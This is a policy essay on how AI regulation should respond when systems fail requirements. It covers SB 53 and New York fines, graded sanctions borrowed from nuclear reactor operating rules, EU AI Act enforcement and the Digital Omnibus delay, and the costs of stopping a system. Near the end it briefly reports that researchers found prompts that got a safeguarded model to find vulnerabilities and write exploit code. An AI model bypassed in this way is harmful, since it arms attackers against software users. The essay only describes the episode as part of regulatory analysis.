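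The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. So the best-known critics of the June events aren't really arguing for a fail-open default. They think officials will find a way to stop a model that frightens them, whether or not a licensing law exists, and would do less damage with a limited power. The June events support this view, since the government restricted access to models under a policy that officially required no permission.

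Those limits would work better against some kinds of abuse than others. Disclosure would work well against secret favors. If the government had to publish the names of everyone with early access, the public would learn at once that one party had a new model and the other didn't. Published standards would let a company show that a competitor got easier treatment. Executive Order 14409 makes this difficult, because agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. An agency could publish its criteria and keep only the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

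Time limits would stop an official from delaying an application indefinitely, provided the law also specified what happens when the time runs out. Court review is less useful against short delays. OpenAI's limited preview lasted about two weeks before the reported approval, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but American judges tend to defer to the government when it cites national security.

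Fail-open rules leave room for favoritism too. Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so a company with a friend in that office could break the law without being sued, and the office could tell the public that it doesn't comment on investigations. But this would save the company at most $1 million per violation, far less than a competitor would lose if an official kept its model off the market.

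### Whether the fines deter anyone

That low ceiling limits abuse but also weakens deterrence. SB 53's fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with annual revenue of $20 billion does so in 26 minutes.

Revenue is a crude measure, however, because a company deciding whether to break a rule will compare the likely fine with the cost of compliance. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs very little, but delaying a launch to build safeguards costs far more. In the earlier invented example, proving compliance cost $2 million, so a developer certain to pay California's maximum fine would still save $1 million by skipping the proof. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would deter that developer only if the chance of paying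 it was above two in three.

Legislators in both states had considered larger sums. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At $10 million, a one-in-five chance of paying would have cancelled out the $2 million saving.

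SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could raise the total fine by counting each day separately. New York City's bias audit law does this for each day of use. Under daily counting, a safeguard missing for the three months a model was on sale could bring a fine of up to about $90 million. The fine would be a minor business expense if the court counted the missing safeguard as one violation.

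Developers also have reputations to protect with customers and investors, who read the news. OpenAI's public defense of its compliance, within about a week of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, shows that this pressure exists. The pressure did not make the company withdraw the model, though it had no reason to if its reading of its framework was right.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk when AI systems act on their own. Penalties work by making people foresee and prevent problems, but a bank that uses an AI agent may have no idea what the agent will do. The company that built the underlying model may know about a weakness and not tell the bank, or the weakness may appear only when several companies' software interacts. Fining the bank then does little to prevent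 the next failure. The objection applies less to frontier developers, who can at least test their own models and delay releasing them, although the July break-in suggests that they get surprised too.

Fines are least convincing when the harm is permanent, because even a company that could pay in full couldn't bring back the dead or recover a copied model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the standard economic account, a fine deters properly only if it equals the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. For $1 billion of damage and a one-in-ten chance, the fine would have to be $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Victims could also sue, since SB 53 doesn't take away their other rights, but a large enough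 disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid them all.

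## The case for graded responses, with nuclear operating rules as the model

A $1 million fine is far too small for a breach that could kill people, but shutting a system down because its transparency report leaves out a language is far too harsh. Supporters of graded defaults want the response to depend on what failed, how long the failure has lasted and whether anyone could undo the harm. They also want legislators or engineers to set the steps in advance, so that officials don't have to devise a response in a hurry under pressure from a company's lawyers.

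### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known argument for graded responses comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The book describes a regulator whose only real sanction is closing a business. Closure puts people out of work and starts a political fight, so the regulator will use it only after an outrageous breach. Companies know this and can commit ordinary breaches without much fear.

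Suppose (with invented numbers) that a shutdown would cost a company $100 million, but the regulator orders one for only 1 breach in 1,000. A breach then costs the company $100,000 on average. If the regulator instead imposed a $2 million fine for 1 breach in 2, the average would be $1 million, ten times as much.

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is a pyramid of sanctions. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Each step is only somewhat harsher than the one before, so the regulator can credibly threaten it. Companies have a reason to cooperate early because they can see where the steps lead.

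An official still has to decide to take each step, and one who is overworked or friendly with the company can stick with the mildest step for years. New York City's rising fines for overdue audits hardly matter if the city seldom looks for violations. The EU's AI Act also escalates, from a demand to correct missing paperwork to removal from the market, but it too relies on officials to act. Under a graded default, the next step takes effect on a set date unless somebody shows that the problem is fixed.

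Starting with the mildest response also makes little sense when the first breach could be a disaster. A graded default therefore needs deadlines and different starting points for different failures.

### A reactor with a broken cooling loop

American nuclear plants have used graded responses for decades. Each reactor has its own technical specifications, a rulebook that forms part of its licence, and there is a standard version of the specifications for each manufacturer's designs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*.

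Much of the rulebook consists of *limiting conditions for operation*. US federal regulations define these as the lowest level of equipment performance required for safe operation. A plant that falls below one must shut down or follow a remedy its specifications permit. The remedy is called a *required action*, and the time allowed for it is the *completion time*.

One such condition covers the cooling water that carries heat away from pumps and other safety equipment. *Westinghouse STS*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard version of the operating rules for Westinghouse reactors, requires two working loops of this water. If a pump breaks and one loop stops working, the plant can keep running on the other for 72 hours while staff repair the broken one. The 72 hours start when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant no longer meets the condition. If the repair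 isn't finished by the deadline, the operators must stop the chain reaction within the next 6 hours and cool the reactor to a state called hot shutdown within 12 hours of that same deadline.

If both loops break, the 72 hours no longer apply. The rules for this system have no entry for two broken loops, so a general shutdown rule applies instead.

| Deadline, in hours from the operator's finding | One loop broken | Both loops broken |
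|---|---|---|
| Finish the repair or begin shutting down | 72 | 1 |
| Chain reaction stopped (hot standby) | 78 | 7 |
| Hot shutdown | 84 | 13 |
| Cold shutdown | Not required | 37 |

The hour before a general shutdown begins is partly for the benefit of the plant's customers. It gives operators time to coordinate the loss of electricity with the people who run the grid, according to *Proposed Generic Letter for Short-Term Technical Specification Improvements* (Denton, 1987). Denton was then head of reactor regulation at the NRC.

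Other failures lead to restrictions first. If one control rod is out of line with its group, the operators have two hours to cut power to 75% or less and five days to confirm that the plant's safety analysis still holds. If two or more are out of line, they have six hours to stop the reactor. If one of the two systems that cool the control room's air fails, the plant has 30 days to repair it. The safety limits, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material, are at the other extreme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a plant that exceeds one must shut down and can't restart without the NRC's permission. The standard specifications give operators one hour to do this if the reactor is running.

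A plant could repair one part just as another failed, and so move from one time limit to the next without ever meeting the full requirement. To prevent this, the NRC requires plants to limit the total time they spend out of compliance through such overlapping failures.

### When nobody has done the test

Much of a reactor's safety equipment sits idle until an accident, so staff have to test it regularly. Until 1987, the standard rules treated a component with an overdue test as if it had failed the test. This started the time limit for repairs, which for some components was only one or two hours, often too short to do the test. A scheduling mistake could therefore force a reactor to shut down even if nothing was wrong with it.

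The NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), usually known as Generic Letter 87-09, called it "overly conservative" to assume that equipment doesn't work when its test is late, because the vast majority of tests find that the equipment works. A late test means that nobody has recently confirmed that the equipment works.

Denton's draft of the letter argues that an immediate shutdown also adds risk. Changing a reactor's power can upset the plant and create a need for the untested component. Staff already busy shutting the reactor down would also be under pressure to rush the test, since completing it would end the shutdown.

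It's hard to say how large this added risk is. NRC's *Issue 59* describes an estimate from the 1980s for a more serious case, in which two backup cooling systems had both failed. The analysts put the chance that the reactor would then lose its normal water supply too at 0.25% during a rapid shutdown and 0.16% for each day of continued running. On those figures, running for one more day was safer than stopping at once, but running for two was more dangerous.

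But the shutdown figure was mostly guesswork. The analysts started with 0.07 water-supply problems a year, spread over an assumed 12 shutdowns. That gives about 0.6% per shutdown, which they rounded up to 1% and halved twice on further assumptions. Without the rounding, the final figure is about 0.15%, and stopping at once comes out slightly safer than running for even one more day. The NRC found the risk very hard to quantify. The estimate shows that, in principle, a short delay can be safer than stopping at once, but it can't be used to decide how long the delay should be.

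Generic Letter 87-09 invited plants to adopt a grace period of up to 24 hours to complete a missed test. If the component failed the test or the grace period ran out, the ordinary time limit for repairs began. Under Denton's draft, the missed test was still a violation that the plant had to report, even if staff completed it within the grace period.

The industry later asked for more time, because some tests take longer than a day to arrange and others require a change in the reactor's operating state. *Forwarding of TSTFs* (Davis, 2000), a submission from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), described a search of 11,393 incident reports from 1995 to 1998, of which 170 concerned missed tests. When staff did the tests, the equipment failed in 12 cases, all involving tests that nobody had ever done on that equipment rather than routine tests that staff had missed.

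That is good evidence that a late routine test at a reactor is a poor indicator of the equipment's condition. But even if all the other 158 reports concerned routine tests, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. The reports also cover only the missed tests that somebody noticed.

The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2001) that it had originally chosen 24 hours by engineering judgment because it had no good way to work out a suitable delay for each case. By 2001, plants already had to assess the risk of maintenance work, and they could assess a late test in the same way.

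The basic calculation is simple. A standby pump can fail unnoticed at any time after its last test, for example because of corrosion or dirt. If it fails at a constant rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, the chance that it is broken rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. The average chance is half of that:

q = ½ × λ × T

Suppose a pump fails about once in 100 months and staff test it every month. The chance that it is broken when the plant needs it averages 0.5%. If staff skip one test, the interval between tests doubles and the average over those two months rises to 1%. The NRC found that delays like this matter much for only a small set of equipment, such as emergency diesel generators, which staff can usually test quickly.

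The grace period is now 24 hours or the normal interval between tests, whichever is longer. For a test due every 18 months, the limit is another 18 months, although the NRC expects plants to do it at the first reasonable opportunity. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the plant must evaluate and manage the risk, with a numerical analysis for important components.

Equipment that staff know to be broken gets no grace period. The current standard specifications also require a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass. That condition is hard to meet for a test nobody has ever done, and Davis's 12 failures involved such tests. NRC's *Case Study 8* (2009) reports that the NRC and the industry were still discussing that year whether the rule covered them.

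### Permission to run past a deadline

Sometimes a plant has to shut down to perform a test it missed. Under the 1987 rules, it could instead ask the NRC for a temporary waiver. Denton explains that the plant had to show in writing that it could run safely while the NRC processed an emergency change to the plant's specifications. An NRC project director could then grant the waiver if a regional official agreed. The NRC later renamed this practice *enforcement discretion*.

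Davis counted more than ten such decisions about missed tests between 1996 and 2000. The NRC based them on the equipment's past reliability, the likelihood that it would pass and, when staff could do the test with the reactor running, how short the requested extension was. The plant had to make this case before its deadline. If the NRC didn't answer in time, the plant still had to shut down the reactor.

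In the 1980s, the NRC estimated that a shutdown cost a plant about $300,000 a day, and an official who refuses a waiver can expect angry calls. The written case and the second official's agreement at least make a careless or corrupt waiver harder to hide.

Even these detailed rules don't cover every situation. *Issue 59* also describes a rule that lets a plant depart from its specifications in an emergency. The people running the plant decide what counts as an emergency, because the NRC concluded that it couldn't usefully define one in advance.

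### Whether the grace period becomes the norm

The main objection to graded defaults is that companies will treat the grace period as extra time and then lobby for more of it. Critics can point to the history of the missed-test rule. Plants that once had an hour or two for some missed tests now have at least a day for most, and sometimes months. In its final notice (Federal Register, 2001), the NRC said a missed test would no longer count as a violation of the specifications if the plant followed the grace-period rule.

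Other limits have loosened too. Plants may run a test late by up to 25% of the normal interval before it counts as missed. In 1987, the standard rules capped the combined length of any three consecutive intervals at 3.25 times the normal interval, so that a plant couldn't use the full 25% every time, but the current standard has no such cap. More than 80% of operating reactors had adopted programs that let them control their own test frequencies, according to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. Plants with an approved method for calculating the risk can now extend the 72-hour limit for the broken cooling loop to as much as 30 days.

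The NRC received six sets of comments on its proposal for the 2001 change, and only one came from outside the industry, from a member of the public. Three came from plant owners, one from NEI and one from a law firm that represents plant owners.

Critics also doubt that the NRC stops reactors when it should. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (Lochbaum, 2013) cites a 1997 finding by Congress's auditors that the NRC wasn't getting plants to fix known safety problems promptly and lacked adequate guidance on when to shut a reactor down. Lochbaum, who directed the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project, argues that the same problems remained 16 years later.

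Defenders can reply that a grace period differs from tolerance if it is short, is on the record and ends in a stop. This is a good reply for broken equipment. Operators usually have three days to fix the cooling loop, and if they don't, the shutdown becomes due without any decision by the NRC.

The reply is weaker for missed tests, where the time limit may no longer be short. The record has also become less public. In 1987, plants had to report missed tests because they were violations. Once missed tests stopped counting as violations, that reason for reporting them disappeared, and the NRC instead required plants to record every missed test in their own systems for tracking and correcting problems. Inspectors can read those entries, but outsiders would now find it harder to repeat the count that the industry used to justify the change.

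Still, the rules were loosened through published proposals, with data and a stated limit. The NRC said a rise in missed tests could make the new rule dangerous and might prompt a review. Under an NRC procedure (2026), inspectors also still verify that tests give objective evidence that important equipment can do its job. This approach is better than a strict deadline that everyone quietly ignores, but it depends on having inspectors.

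### What carries over to AI

A legislator could fairly easily write AI rules with the same structure as these. The lengths of the deadlines are harder to copy, because they depend on things that overseers of AI mostly don't have.

Nuclear plants have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems, and the pump formula wouldn't fit them well anyway. A hiring tool doesn't corrode, so while its software stays the same, three more weeks without an audit add risk mainly if the applicants or the employer's use of the tool change. A frontier model constantly gets new users and tools, and people deliberately look for ways to make it misbehave, so its failure rate is unlikely to stay constant. The clock for an AI system should therefore start after any major change to the system or its use, as well as on a fixed date.

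Reactors also have backup equipment. The NRC designed its standard specifications so that a single failure wouldn't disable an essential safety system, and allowing 72 hours to fix a broken cooling loop is reasonable because the other loop still works. Some AI systems have a rough equivalent, such as a recruiter who checks every rejection, or a permission system that still blocks an agent's dangerous actions while a separate monitor is down.

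But the NRC's 2001 evaluation points out that one stress can affect several components at once. That could be a bigger problem in AI, because two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same attack. An overseer should allow a grace period only if the remaining safeguard is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the one that failed.

The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. AI companies have no equivalent, though the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside them. On-site inspectors matter because a plant's own operator determines when a requirement has not been met, which starts the time allowed for a response. The operator can lose a personal licence, and an inspector at the plant can read the log. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judged for itself whether its model had met the condition for extra safeguards, without either check.

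Finally, reactor operators know which safe state they are trying to reach and how long it takes to reach it. Whether an AI system has a comparable state depends on who relies on the system and whether anyone can still switch it off.

For the hiring tool, the reactor rules suggest treating a late audit differently from a missing first audit or a failed one. A tool that passed last year and hasn't changed could get a few weeks' grace while a recruiter checks every rejection. The employer would have to tell the city about the delay on the first day, and the vendor's software would stop the tool when the time ran out. A tool with no previous audit would get no grace period, and one that failed its audit would immediately face restrictions or a stop. New York would first have to set a pass-fail standard for the audits.

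## How the EU AI Act responds to missing paperwork and to danger

The EU's AI Act requires much more of hiring tools than a recent audit, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements until December 2027. The Act treats recruitment software as *high-risk*, along with AI used in areas such as education, policing and border control. The company that develops and sells a high-risk system, which the Act calls the *provider*, must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it.

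The Act's default is fail-closed before a high-risk system goes on sale, so a system that fails a requirement may not be sold. Once the system is on sale, the default is a graded response, but an official or a company has to take nearly every step.

### Getting onto the market

A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system until it has carried out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also sign an EU declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and, for most uses on the high-risk list, register the system in an EU database.

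The provider of a hiring tool does the assessment itself. An outside testing organisation, called a *notified body*, takes part only for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products like medical devices that often need outside testing anyway. A hiring tool therefore needs no independent approval before launch, and skipping the assessment doesn't affect how well it runs.

Other companies in the supply chain partly check the provider's compliance. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires an importer to confirm that the provider did the assessment, and a distributor to look for the CE mark and the declaration. Neither may put a system on the market if it has good reason to think the system breaks the requirements. But a European provider that sells from its own website has no importer and may have no distributor.

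Article 46 allows an exception. A national regulator, which the Act calls a *market surveillance authority*, may temporarily let a system onto its country's market before the provider has finished the assessment if there is an exceptional reason, such as public security or protecting people's lives. The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements, so the waiver covers only the procedure.

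Under Article 46, police and civil protection authorities may use a system in an emergency before requesting the regulator's permission. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The article doesn't specify what happens if the regulator never answers, so presumably they could keep using the system. Police who run face recognition on recorded footage usually have to request permission from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and must stop and delete the data if permission is refused. The Act also sets no outcome if this request goes unanswered.

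### When the paperwork is missing

The European Commission's text of Article 83 lists seven formal failures, such as a missing registration. A regulator that finds one must tell the provider to fix it within a period the regulator chooses. If the failure continues, the regulator must take proportionate action to restrict the system, ban its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

This approach is reasonable for weak evidence of danger, but it is much looser than the reactor rules, under which a reactor can be required to shut down without any decision by the NRC. An EU regulator has to discover the failure, set a deadline, notice that the deadline has passed and then order a restriction. If the regulator misses any step, the system stays on sale. A missing registration is especially easy to overlook because the database lists only registered systems.

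The regulator can also seek a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A provider that registers late but within the repair period may therefore still have to pay a fine.

Public bodies face a stricter rule than private companies. If a city council finds that a high-risk hiring tool it plans to use isn't in the EU database, it must not use it, whereas a supermarket chain could go ahead with the same tool.

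A missing EU representative deserves more suspicion than other formal failures. A provider outside the EU must appoint one, and the representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and immediately tell the regulator why. Its absence may therefore mean that someone who knew the company well has just resigned over a suspected violation, so the regulator should ask why the representative is missing before allowing the usual repair period.

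### When the system is dangerous

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A regulator with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the regulator orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the regulator must restrict or ban the system in its own country.

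The regulator then informs the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified, and the other countries must also act against the system. The period is 30 days for a system that breaks one of the Act's bans, such as the ban on social scoring. An Article 46 waiver also counts as justified if nobody objects within 15 days. In both cases, the first regulator's decision stands if nobody objects, even if the regulator was careless.

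*Article 82*, reproduced by RGPD, covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. After an evaluation, the regulator must require the company to remove the risk within a period the regulator may set. The 15-day limit doesn't apply. The system's compliance doesn't help the people at risk, but the company has done what the law required, and a problem the requirements didn't anticipate may take longer to fix.

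Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for a regulator to act. Disabling is a realistic option for software that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off for every customer at once.

The Act calls the organisation using the system the *deployer*. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk must suspend use and inform the regulator and the system's provider or distributor.

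| Article | What starts the process | Time allowed for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | Regulator finds missing or faulty paperwork | Set by the regulator |
| 79 | Regulator finds that a risky system breaks the Act | 15 working days at most |
| 82 | Regulator finds that a compliant high-risk system is still risky | Set by the regulator |
| 20 | Provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act | None: it must act immediately |
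| 26 | Deployer has reason to think the system may create a risk | None: it must suspend use |

The duties on providers and deployers depend on what a company has reason to think, although they look like the strictest in the table. A company that never tests its tool for bias will have less reason to think something is wrong. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, under Article 73, to report serious incidents, which is meant to prevent this.

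### A hiring tool that nobody registered

Suppose that in March 2028 a German company starts selling a tool that scores job applicants. (The company, dates and numbers are invented.) The company has done the conformity assessment and signed the declaration, but has forgotten to register the tool.

In May, a regulator reads about the tool in a trade magazine and can't find it in the database. The regulator gives the company 30 days to register it under Article 83. The company registers on day 20, and the case ends, perhaps with a fine. Employers use the tool throughout. Nobody has learned whether it treats women fairly, because a provider can register a tool without reporting how different groups score.

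In September, a rejected applicant complains to the regulator with evidence that the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men. This gives the regulator reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so it brings in the national equality body and begins an Article 79 evaluation. After 90 days, it concludes that the company trained the tool on unrepresentative data, which breaks the Act's requirements. It gives the company the full 15 working days to comply. The company can't retrain the tool that quickly, so the regulator bans the tool in Germany.

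If the tool scores 1,000 applicants a day, it scores 90,000 people during the evaluation and another 21,000 during the three weeks. About four in five of them are scored before the 15-day limit starts. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, and the tool can keep running until the evaluation ends unless the regulator uses some other power.

The company or its customers could have prevented most of this. An employer that heard about the complaint in September and took it seriously should have suspended the tool. The company should have corrected or disabled the tool as soon as it had reason to think the training data broke the rules. But a company that disputes the applicant's evidence can tell itself that it doesn't have a reason yet, much as OpenAI relied on its own reading of its safety framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

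A graded default would close this gap by restricting the tool when the evaluation starts. For example, recruiters might have to check every rejection until the regulator decides. To stop competitors from triggering the restriction with groundless complaints, it could begin only once the regulator has the sufficient reason that Article 79 already requires for an evaluation.

### When the testing body loses its designation

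The hiring tool doesn't need an outside certificate, but some biometric systems and many AI products do. Providers that need one can become non-compliant because of someone else's mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for uses on the high-risk list and five years for AI in regulated products. Renewal requires a new assessment, and the article includes no grace period for providers still waiting for one. If a system stops meeting the requirements while its certificate is valid, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider is also the notified body's customer, which may tempt the body to be lenient.

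A country can suspend a notified body that does poor work, or withdraw its designation, and a body can also simply close. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* gives the conditions under which its existing certificates stay valid:

| What happens to the notified body | What keeps its certificates valid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| It closes | Another body agrees in writing to take over | Up to nine months, by which time the new body must finish a full assessment |
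| Its country suspends or restricts it | The country confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem, or somebody remains able to look after the certificates | During the suspension or restriction |
| Its country withdraws its designation | The provider's country confirms that there is no risk, and another body takes over immediately | Nine months, with possible three-month extensions |

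If a notified body is suspended and can't look after its certificates, the provider has three months to confirm that another body will do so temporarily. After a withdrawal, the new body has 12 months to finish its assessment, but the certificates normally last only nine. Article 36 caps extensions at "12 months in total", and it isn't clear whether this includes the first nine. These rules don't protect certificates that the old body should never have issued.

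The system may keep running for a limited time while something else still provides protection, as a reactor may with a broken cooling loop. If nobody confirms that the system is safe or takes over the certificate, the default is fail-closed. This is fair to the public but hard on a provider that did nothing wrong and can't find another notified body in time. Medical-device makers have already faced this problem.

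The Omnibus eases the shortage a little. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

### General-purpose models

Developers can release general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in the EU without prior approval. They must document their models, among other duties, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning harms on a very large scale.

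Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that could be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53.

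The default is still fail-open, since the model stays available until the Commission acts. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer, and if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promises binding and close the matter. It has had its Article 93 powers only since August 2, 2026, too short a time to judge how willing it is to recall a popular model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

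The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising products built on these models. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would handle the case instead of a national regulator. The office can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it doesn't. For the company with $20 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about $2.7 million a day, and the total grows daily without a new decision.

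A national regulator that suspects such a product can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Act sets no consequence for a late reply, and the product keeps running in the meantime.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have taken effect.

| Obligation | Old date | New date |
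|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

Of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed only those that define the systems and set requirements and duties for them. The articles on conformity assessment, certificates and registration took effect in August 2026, but they cover no systems until the definition applies. Regulators can already use Article 79, but only to enforce rules that are in force, such as the outright bans.

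The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, although the Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish them by April 2025. The Act requires, for instance, an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number. Standards turn such phrases into tests, and once the EU has officially published a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies. Without standards, a provider has to guess what a regulator will accept and may have to redo the work later. Providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body to assess them, and countries had been slow to set up the arrangements for those bodies.

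Many countries were also late in designating their national regulators. The deadline was August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin in practice only once a country has set up its authority. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission warned that implementation problems could jeopardise key parts of the Act.

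The case for a delay was strong because starting on time would have made companies liable for failing tests that nobody had written. Regulators in 27 countries might also have interpreted the same vague phrase differently. The European Parliament backed its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The Commission had proposed that the rules apply 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies would know when the rules started, but fixed dates also removed the chance of an earlier start. The rules will now begin on December 2, 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

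In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing. If compliance costs €300,000 a year (an invented figure), a provider that was ready in August 2026 and keeps up its compliance work will spend €400,000 more than an unprepared competitor by December 2027. Some of that spending is still useful, since tests for bias also help a company comply with discrimination law. And the unprepared companies weren't to blame for the missing standards. But companies deciding how seriously to take the December 2027 deadline know that the last one was postponed only days before it was due.

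The EU could have reduced this reward by keeping the original deadline for duties that don't need technical standards. A company can register a hiring tool and keep records of its use without knowing how regulators will measure accuracy. Regulators would then have had a list of the high-risk systems on the market during the 16-month delay, and companies would have had to do at least part of the work on time.

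The later start date may have its most lasting effect through the Act's exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the provider may keep selling new copies of the same model. By delaying the rules, legislators therefore gave a potentially permanent exemption to hiring tools released during the additional 16 months. Exempt systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

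If the German company in the example had launched its tool in November 2027 instead of March 2028, it wouldn't have had to register. Read literally, the exemption would also put the company outside Article 79, so applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The company would also have a reason not to redesign a biased tool, because a significant change would bring the tool under the full Act.

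## Whether an AI system can be stopped safely

EU regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system, and supporters of a fail-closed default want some systems to stop without an order. Either way, a stop helps only if the system does less harm switched off than running. That often isn't true of a driverless car in the middle of a junction. For a model that hospitals or network defenders rely on, whether it's true depends on what else they can use.

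### A rough cost comparison

Suppose a system has failed a check and nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is, H the harm it does each day if so, and C the daily cost of switching it off. A restricted mode leaves a share r of the harm and costs a share s of what a full stop would cost. The average daily costs are then:

- Keep running: pH
- Restrict: prH + sC
- Stop: C

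As an illustration, take the invented figures H = $10 million, C = $0.5 million, r = 0.3 and s = 0.2.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Keep running | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 million | $0.16 million | $0.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |

Restricting the system leads to the smallest loss when p is 2%, and stopping it leads to the smallest loss when p is 20%. With these figures, it makes sense to keep the system running if p is below about 1.4% and to stop it if p is above about 13%.

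The answer changes a lot with C, the daily cost of stopping the system. If a hospital depends on the system and stopping it costs $5 million a day, stopping is never the cheapest choice, because restricting the system costs $4 million a day even if it is certainly dangerous.

For any H and C, restricting the system can be the best option only if r + s, the share of the harm that remains plus the share of the loss from a stop that the restriction causes, is less than 1. If a restricted mode removes half the harm and causes half the loss of a stop, its total loss is the average of running and stopping, so it can't be better than the better of the two.

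A comparison of daily harms leaves out whether each harm can be undone. A hospital can switch a model back on tomorrow, but nobody can recover stolen data or recall a published method of attack. If a test will show within a few days whether the system is dangerous, stopping it is a better choice than it looks from the daily figures, because the operator can still restart the system or leave it off once the result arrives.

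The comparison also treats p as fixed, although the default can change it. In the earlier invented example of overdue audits, the threat of a stop raised p from 14% to 60%. Restricting and stopping cost about the same here when p is 14%, but at 60% restricting costs $1.9 million a day, nearly four times as much as stopping. If the threat leads owners to hide failures instead, however, the overseer can't choose between restricting and stopping.

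### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

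At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick gave no reason, set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

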